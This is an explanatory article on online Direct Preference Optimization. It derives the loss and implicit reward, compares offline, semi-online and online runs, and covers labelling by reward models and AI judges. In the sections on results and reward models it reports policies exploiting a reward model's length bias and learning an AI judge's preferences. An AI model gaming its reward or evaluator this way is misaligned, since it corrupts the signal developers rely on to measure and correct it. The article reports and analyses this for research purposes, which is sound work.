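# Online DPO: labelling fresh responses with a reward model or with the model's own likelihoods

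## What is DPO, and what changes when it is run online?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does, which is to shift a model towards answers people like without letting it drift too far from where it started. In the original version, all the pairs exist before training begins. In the online version, the model writes new responses as it trains, and each new pair needs a label. A separately trained reward model can supply the label. The probabilities that the model itself gives to the two responses might also supply it, and they take very little computation. The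 derivation of DPO gives a reason to expect those probabilities to carry some information about quality.

### From comparisons to a loss

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

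$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent.

RLHF uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a score, and they adjust it until its scores make the labels in the preference data as probable as possible. Then they train the language model against those scores. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, and the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The objective is

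$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can produce text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

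Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers cannot directly differentiate this objective through the generation of a response. They instead use reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called PPO, which repeatedly generates responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. This procedure keeps four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

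DPO avoids the loop because the objective has an exact solution on paper. Divide it by $-\beta$ and write out the KL term, and the task for each prompt becomes to minimise the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That product does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, makes it one:

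$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward.

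As a recipe for building that policy the formula is close to useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it takes the same value for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to maximise the probability of the labels. Writing $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the loss on one pair is

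$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with a log ratio of probabilities where the score used to be. That log ratio is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

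The implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made a response. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution loses no generality: as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function has a counterpart of this form that differs from it only by a term depending on the prompt. Because of that term, implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt, but comparing them across prompts means little. The proof covers what such a reward can represent and doesn't guarantee that finite training on noisy labels will give a policy an accurate one.

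### One pair, worked through

A language model computes a response's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). The response's log-probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and it is well below zero even for a short answer. The following example uses two responses, A and B, and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

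| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −42 | +2 | 0.2 |
| B | −38 | −35 | −3 | −0.3 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.5, so the policy's implied probability that A is better is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$ if the label favours A and $-\log 0.38 = 0.97$ if it favours B. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69.

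B is about 7 times more likely than A under the policy, but A has the higher implicit reward because B was about 1,100 times more likely than A under the reference model. Raw likelihood and implicit reward can thus rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Training has shifted the odds towards A by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, but with $\beta = 0.1$ this corresponds to only a 62 percent preference for A.

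A gradient step on the loss raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, scaling both changes by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The sigmoid factor is large when the implicit reward disagrees with the label. For A and B, it is 0.38 if the label favours A and 0.62 if it favours B. When the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly, a mistaken label therefore produces a larger update than a correct one would. If the current implicit reward supplies the label, the two always agree, so the sigmoid factor never exceeds 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

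The loss also doesn't fix the absolute probabilities, since it depends only on the difference. Both responses can become less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one falls faster. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which the probability of the better response does fall over training.

### Who wrote the responses, when the labels arrived, and who gave them

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the model is then trained on those labels. They acknowledged that developers would rather reuse public datasets, where another model has usually written the responses. Their own dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations in which an unidentified language model had written the paired responses. To reduce the mismatch between that model and the reference model, they first fine-tuned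 their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference.

Three facts about a preference pair can vary independently: who or what wrote the responses, whether they were labelled before or during training, and who or what labelled them. For example, people can label fresh responses from the current policy, and a language model can label a fixed collection of text written by strangers. Descriptions of preference training often conflate these facts. Winata and colleagues do distinguish the sampling terms, calling a method online when it collects new examples during training and on-policy when the model being trained generates the examples.

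*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single parameter, $s$, to set the timing. One copy of the model generates responses and another is trained, and $s$ is the number of training updates between transfers of the current weights from the second copy to the first.

| Regime | Who writes the responses | When the labels arrive |
|---|---|---|
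| Offline DPO | Other models, or the policy as it stood before training | All before the first update |
| Iterative DPO | The policy at the start of each round | Between rounds |
| Fully online DPO ($s = 1$) | The policy as it now stands | Before every update |

In offline DPO the dataset never changes. The starting model may have written the responses itself, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline baseline, but they still become outdated as each update moves the policy further from the model that wrote them. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy writes responses to a whole set of prompts, a labeller marks them, and the policy trains on the result. The updated policy then writes the next set. If $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model's weights, then at $s = 1$ every batch comes from the latest weights. Lanchantin and colleagues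 also ran settings in between, with $s$ at 5, 10 or 100, which they call semi-online. These settings are practical because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

All of these regimes use the same loss, but the reference model may differ. Some online runs keep the original reference throughout, and others occasionally replace it with a recent copy of the policy. Each replacement resets every implicit reward to zero, and from then on the implicit reward reflects only what training has changed since the replacement. Anyone using the implicit reward as a labeller has to decide which reference to measure against.

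### A labeller inside the training loop

Offline DPO needs no labeller during training because all the pairs were judged beforehand. Online DPO trains on responses the policy has just written, so its pairs must be judged during the run. Suppose each update uses 64 pairs, the default batch size of Rafailov and colleagues, and the run lasts 1,500 updates, the length of Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs. Fully online training then needs 96,000 new judgements, and each update must wait for its own 64. Developers have a reason to accept this extra labelling, since published comparisons mostly favour online training over offline, according to Xiao and colleagues.

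People can give the labels, but they are slow and expensive at such volumes. An explicit reward model can score every response automatically; Lanchantin and colleagues used one called Athene-RM-8B and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. An external judge model, usually a stronger general-purpose language model, can compare the responses in place of a person, which is how Xiao and colleagues describe the method of Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Or the policy can label its own responses, either by answering a written request to judge them or through the probabilities it assigns to them. (Mathematics problems with known answers are an easier case. There a program can check the final answer, and Lanchantin and colleagues trained on such problems as well.)

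The choice of labeller affects the training target as well as the cost. The derivation assumes that a reward $r$ generates the labels, and DPO steers the policy towards the optimum for that reward, whatever it is. When a reward model provides the labels, its errors therefore become part of the target. If the policy labels the pairs itself, they add no outside judgement, and whatever the policy knows about quality has to come from its earlier training.

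DPO was attractive because it needed no separate reward model, but running it online with a reward model as the labeller brings that component back. A policy that has already had a round of DPO has an implicit reward of its own, which could label the responses instead. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues suggested future work on whether a DPO policy could label its own responses and so make good use of prompts for which nobody had collected preferences.

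### The usual dataset and the usual tests

Many experiments in this literature use *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from 63,967 instructions. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Pairing a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one gives a DPO example. Training a new policy on these pairs is offline DPO, because other models wrote the responses and GPT-4 labelled them before training began.

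GPT-4's scores only partly match human preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four human-labelled datasets. On average, it picked the response people preferred 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

AlpacaEval 2 tests how well a model follows instructions. The model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same fixed set of 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. This raw figure is easy to inflate with long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that prompting the baseline model to be verbose rather than concise raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9 percent to 64.3 percent.

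To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate to estimate what it would have been if the answers had been equally long. In the same experiment, the baseline model's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It corrects only for length, so any other habit that the judge favours can still raise the win rate.

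Arena-Hard, another test of instruction-following, also uses a language model as judge. Lanchantin and colleagues ran both tests with two judges, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and GPT-4o. On AlpacaEval 2, with the older judge, their fully online DPO model reached a length-controlled win rate of 83.1 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, 56 points above the starting model. GPT-4o gave lower win rates overall, though the two judges broadly agreed on which training methods did better. Because the win rate is so high for an 8-billion-parameter model, the model probably learned something about the judge's preferences as well as about answering questions.

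Even so, such judges are not arbitrary. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from a DPO model and a PPO model, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 67 to 70 percent of the time, depending on its instructions, and the raters agreed with one another 65 percent of the time. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and a close relative of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2. A policy that has learned GPT-4's preferences from its training labels, directly or through a reward model fitted to them, has an advantage because the judge has similar preferences. A policy that labelled its own responses may get less of that advantage.

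## How much does labelling fresh responses help?

The main argument for labelling fresh responses during training is that the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Training also changes the probability of every other response, and a fixed dataset does little to control those changes.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. The dataset contains many comparisons of A with B and none that involve C.

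Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 73 percent of those comparisons. The loss is therefore lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, which happens whenever the policy makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. Many policies meet that condition:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true rewards | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
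| C left where the reference had it | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Most probability on C | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

All of these policies reach the minimum loss, including the one that gives the worst response nine times out of ten. The reference model doesn't always rule that policy out, because its influence can be weak. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when each prompt has just one pair with one label, the policies that minimise the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, trained policies still resemble their reference, which the paper attributes to implicit constraints on training, such as stopping early.

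Probability moves away from the labelled responses in real training runs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked the winning responses in their datasets while training with IPO, a close relative of DPO. Those responses became less likely in every type of run, and their likelihood fell most steeply in offline training. Since the likelihood of the losing responses usually fell even further, the probability went to unlabelled text.

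Online sampling corrects this in the toy case. If C's probability rises to 0.5, half of all sampled pairs contain C and one other response. The labeller usually marks C as worse, and the update lowers C's probability again.

C could also have been the best response. If its reward were 2 instead of −2, the best policy would choose it half the time, but the same dataset would contain no evidence of this. Coverage is how well the distribution that produced the data, called the sampler, represents the target policy's responses. A simple measure is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability under the sampler, with larger ratios meaning worse coverage. If the target chooses C half the time and the sampler writes it once in 100 responses, the ratio for C is 50. If the sampler never writes C, the ratio is infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song,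 Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to explain why online reinforcement learning and offline DPO can differ even when both start with the same preference data.

### Offline, semi-online and online runs

The most direct recent test comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who kept the labeller the same and varied how often the copy of the model that generated responses received new weights. Every run in the table below started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each training pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The open-ended requests came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model labelled the responses.

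They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. In the table, $s$ is again the number of updates between refreshes. The mathematics columns give accuracy in percent. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-controlled win rates with the older GPT-4 judge, and the Arena-Hard column gives scores with GPT-4o as judge.

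| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
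| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieved a little over half the improvement that online DPO did. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so their order means little.

Open-ended requests needed more frequent refreshes. Training at $s = 100$ was too unstable with the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used. At $s = 10$, the model nearly matched fully online training on AlpacaEval 2 but closed less than half of the gap between offline and online training on Arena-Hard. At $s = 5$, it closed almost all of that gap. They conclude that semi-online training performs about as well as fully online training. Their results mostly support this, but the longest safe interval between refreshes seems to depend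 on the task.

The size of the offline deficit is harder to interpret. In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online runs regularly updated the reference model, while the offline run kept the original. When the online run also kept the original, its answers could become extremely short and its accuracy dropped. In the open-ended experiments, the reference stayed fixed on every schedule, but there were only 1,000 prompts, so a run of 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each used every prompt 48 times. The offline model may have trained on the same pairs dozens of times, while the online model got new pairs on every pass.

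Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the far larger set of UltraFeedback prompts, again with one reward model labelling everything. Three passes over pairs from the starting model raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0 to 41.3 percent, while three rounds with new responses each time raised it to 45.4 percent. The online run therefore gained about 4 points more, compared with 30 for Lanchantin and colleagues, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Kim and colleagues' online run also received three times as many labelled pairs, so some of the 4 points could come from more data.

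### Explanations of the gap

Tang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of more data from the effect of fresh data. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to relabel four public datasets. They trained the offline policies directly on those labels. For the online policies, they fitted a smaller, 770-million-parameter model to the same labels and used it to label new responses. They then used the large model to compare the finished policies' answers with those of a fixed baseline.

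Tang and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model, because policies that move further from it have had more opportunity to improve. Online training generally did better in this comparison. It also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though only slightly higher on two.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policies did better simply because they learned from a greater variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run along with its label. Training a new policy on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the two policies make the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs, so the new policy still saw all the same data, but no longer saw each pair when it was likely to write something similar. On most datasets, this did little better than ordinary offline training. On Chat Arena, a dataset of side-by-side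 chatbot comparisons, it came close to matching online training. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the model generating responses can lag somewhat behind the policy being trained.

Poor responses in the original datasets didn't explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in every pair with a strong policy, taken from the end of online training, and labelled them with the large model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, even though that model was weaker. For offline training, the responses' similarity to what the policy would write mattered more than their quality.

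Offline policies were also better at telling good responses from bad in the original pairs. Their implicit rewards were higher for the preferred response 60 to 70 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the online policies stayed at around 50 percent or below. The online policies still wrote better answers. Online training doesn't require a policy to rank a fixed set of pairs, because the training data changes with the policy.

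Tang and colleagues' results on the loss function and model size are less conclusive. When they fine-tuned only on the better response in each pair, the gap remained on most datasets, but shuffled online data now matched online training. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, and shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of the three tasks. Current models are often much larger, so variety may explain more of the gap for them than it did in the main experiments.

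Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared a broader set of methods on toy problems and full language models. Methods tended to do better if they sampled from the current policy or lowered the probability of some responses, as DPO does with the loser of each pair. The benefits added up when a method did both. Tajwar and colleagues explain that such methods shift probability between particular responses faster than fine-tuning on good examples alone. According to Tang and colleagues, the paper also found cases where online training had no clear advantage, such as when the responses with the highest reward were already within the range of the offline data. The coverage argument predicts this, since new samples add little when the dataset already contains the best responses.

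### A proof that fresh batches speed up learning

Kim and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting the advantage can be very large. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numerical features of a response, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Real language models learn their features too, so this is a considerable simplification.

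A comparison is informative about $\theta$ only to the extent that the two responses have different features. Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage through the feature covariance $V(\pi)$, a matrix that describes how much the features vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by a sampler $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

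In other words, the target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampler's in any direction of feature space. $C$ is never larger than the highest probability ratio, the measure used in the toy case, and may be much smaller. $C(R)$ is the worst coverage among all policies whose weights lie within a distance $R$ of the target's.

The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and come from the true preferences, and that some choice of $\theta$ gives the target policy exactly. The target's responses must also vary in every feature direction, and $C(R)$ has to grow in a regular way with distance. In each round the current policy writes a batch of pairs, and the learner then finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on that batch, with the original reference model in place throughout. With $\beta$ of order $1/R$, the number of labelled pairs needed to bring the weights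 within $\varepsilon$ of the target is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{online}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

In the worst case, the offline bound applies to any method that learns only from pairs written by the starting model. For example, with $R = 10$, $C(R) = 22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about 2.2 million pairs and online training needs about 100,000, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

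The difference arises because coverage improves during online training. A batch of about $C(R)$ pairs is enough to bring the policy closer to the target. This improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative, so the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until the batch size limits further progress. Offline training has to reach the same accuracy with its initial coverage.

Online training still needs that first batch. If the starting model writes the best kind of response once in a million attempts, the online policy will also take about a million attempts to find it. Kim and colleagues' experiments show steady gains from round to round, but they measure win rates, which can't confirm the predicted rate of convergence.

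Their analysis also gives a reason not to replace the reference model with the latest policy every round. Each round would then apply the full reward again on top of the previous result, and after enough rounds the policy would give only the highest-reward response. However, Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs were more stable when they updated the reference. Concentrating on correct answers may do little damage when answers are simply right or wrong, though the model's word choices became much less varied in those runs.

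### The case for offline training

Offline training is simpler and takes less compute. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate responses during the run. With offline training, researchers can generate responses once, or use someone else's, and reuse the labels in later experiments. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes offline training useful for prototypes and for groups with limited resources, even if online training usually gives better results.

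They also point out that most comparisons put online training up against DPO or closely related losses, so some of the gap might reflect weaknesses in those losses. One such weakness appears in a theorem of theirs. If a DPO-style loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Their alternative, EXPO, avoids this. One version defines the policy's preference between two responses directly from their probabilities,

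$$p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

and uses squared error to pull it towards a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l) - \lambda\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \succ y_l) - (1-\lambda)\big)^2$$

Starting from a Llama-3 8B base model, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7 percent for DPO. The improvement is similar in size to what Kim and colleagues got from fresh responses, though the starting models differ. Both methods had a raw win rate of about 14.6 percent. Hu and colleagues did not include an online run in this comparison, so it is still unclear how much of the online advantage a better offline loss could remove.

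This version of EXPO also doesn't solve the toy problem, because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. Another version adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. That would stop C's probability from rising to 0.9. But C has no label, so the loss contains no information that could lower C's probability from 0.2 to the ideal 0.02, or raise it to 0.5 if C were the best response.

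A fixed dataset can also help more if someone designs it for the purpose. Kim and colleagues describe a method that draws half of its pairs from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen before training to cover the features evenly. In their simplified setting, the method needs only two rounds and no longer depends on the starting model's coverage, but they did not try it on a language model. Hu and colleagues note that better offline losses would still be useful to people who train online, since online methods can use the same losses on fresh pairs.

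### Fresh responses and better labels

Many comparisons of online and offline DPO change the labeller as well as the responses. If the offline baseline uses human labels on old responses and the online run uses a strong AI judge on new ones, either change could explain an improvement. Lanchantin et al. and Kim et al. avoided this problem by using the same labeller for every schedule within a task.

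Tang and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence, because the online policies did better even though the offline policies had better labels. The offline labels came from the same large model that judged the final results. The online labels came from a smaller, less accurate imitation of that model, which became even less accurate as the policies moved away from its training data.

That smaller model still supplied information the policies lacked. Tang and colleagues found that implicit rewards ranked the policies' own fresh responses no better than chance, even for policies trained online, so fresh responses alone would not have been enough in these experiments.

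Online training can hurt performance when the labeller rewards the wrong qualities. In Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs, answers grew longer over time as the model exploited the reward model's bias towards longer answers. The fully online model's score on Math500, a mathematics test, also fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. A fully online model trained with the answer checker reached 58.7 percent, but it also trained on different prompts, so the labeller may not explain the whole difference. A third model, trained on both kinds of prompt with the appropriate labeller for each, scored 57.3 percent on Math500 and kept its gains on open-ended requests.

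## How does a separate reward model or judge supply the labels?

Guo and colleagues (2024) had a separate large language model choose between two of the policy's responses at every step of DPO training. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, scored several responses per prompt with a trained reward model and updated the policy in rounds.

### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model (the annotator) chooses the better one, and the policy takes a gradient step on the DPO loss. The gradient treats the responses and the label as fixed data, even though both depend on the policy's current weights. Language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Guo and colleagues had the annotator compare each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

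The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, and the annotator was a large version. The three training tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones. The offline DPO runs used the human labels that came with the datasets.

On summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000. A separate model, Gemini Pro, judged these comparisons because a policy can learn habits that only its own annotator rates highly. Human raters then compared the best online and offline models. Online DPO won 64 percent of the comparisons on summaries and lost 8 percent, with ties making up the rest. It won 59 percent and lost 20 percent on helpfulness, and won 60 percent and lost 4 percent on harmlessness.

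These results don't isolate the value of fresh responses, since the online runs also had a different labeller. They do show that a prompted model's labels can be good enough for online training to beat offline training on human preferences, as judged by human raters. The prompted model's preferences are also easy to change. When Guo and colleagues told it to prefer shorter responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and they were still better than the starting model's. Changing a reward model's preferences would normally require retraining it.

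### A recipe with a reward model

Dong and colleagues wanted a procedure that open-source groups could afford. They trained a reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets and used it in place of human labellers. Their policy started as a Llama-3-8B base model that they had fine-tuned on instructions. Each of three rounds used 20,000 prompts and went as follows:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature gives more varied text.
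2. The reward model scores every response.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a training pair, unless they are identical.
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the original fine-tuned model as the reference.
5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

Each round continued from the previous round's weights. Restarting from the fine-tuned model each time would have taken about twice as long, and Dong and colleagues saw no drop in performance without it. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and percent accuracy for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (a test for common misconceptions).

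| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 53.4 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 61.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 60.4 |

The 9-point gain over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 lies between the 4 points that Kim and colleagues found and the 30 that Lanchantin and colleagues found. Such figures are hard to compare across papers because they depend on how the judge is configured. Another configuration of the AlpacaEval judge gave the same iterative model a score of 37.2 instead of 31.3.

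### Which pairs to train on

When more than two responses are sampled for a prompt, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring ones makes the labels more reliable. Suppose the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The reward model then ranks two random responses correctly 75 percent of the time. With the highest- and lowest-scoring of 8 responses, the label is right about 96 percent of the time, because their scores are much further apart. Extra samples soon help less, since going from 8 responses to 16 only widens the average gap from 2.8 to 3.5 standard deviations of the score.

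The same selection also selects for the reward model's errors. In this example, half of the average score gap between winner and loser comes from a real difference in quality and half from error. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a consistent error, such as a bonus for length, pushes in the same direction in every pair, so the policy learns it.

Dong and colleagues justify pairing the best and worst of $n$ samples as a form of exploration. In the theory they build on, one policy makes the best use of existing data, while a second produces responses that differ from the first policy's in informative ways without moving too far from it. Their pairing approximates this. The distribution of the best response has a KL divergence from the policy of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for 8 samples, so both responses in the pair stay close to what the policy normally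 writes.

Choosing which pairs to label could also reduce the number of labels needed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random pairs with pairs chosen by an active-learning method, which tries to find the most informative examples. The method first keeps the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its own responses. It then picks the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in implicit reward, and an outside model labels them.

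The labellers included DeBERTa, a small, fairly old reward model; Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model with 8 billion parameters; Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety; and prompted models from the GPT-5 family. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B trained on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three runs. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by the model that labelled the training pairs. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

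| Labeller | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 60.2 | 60.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
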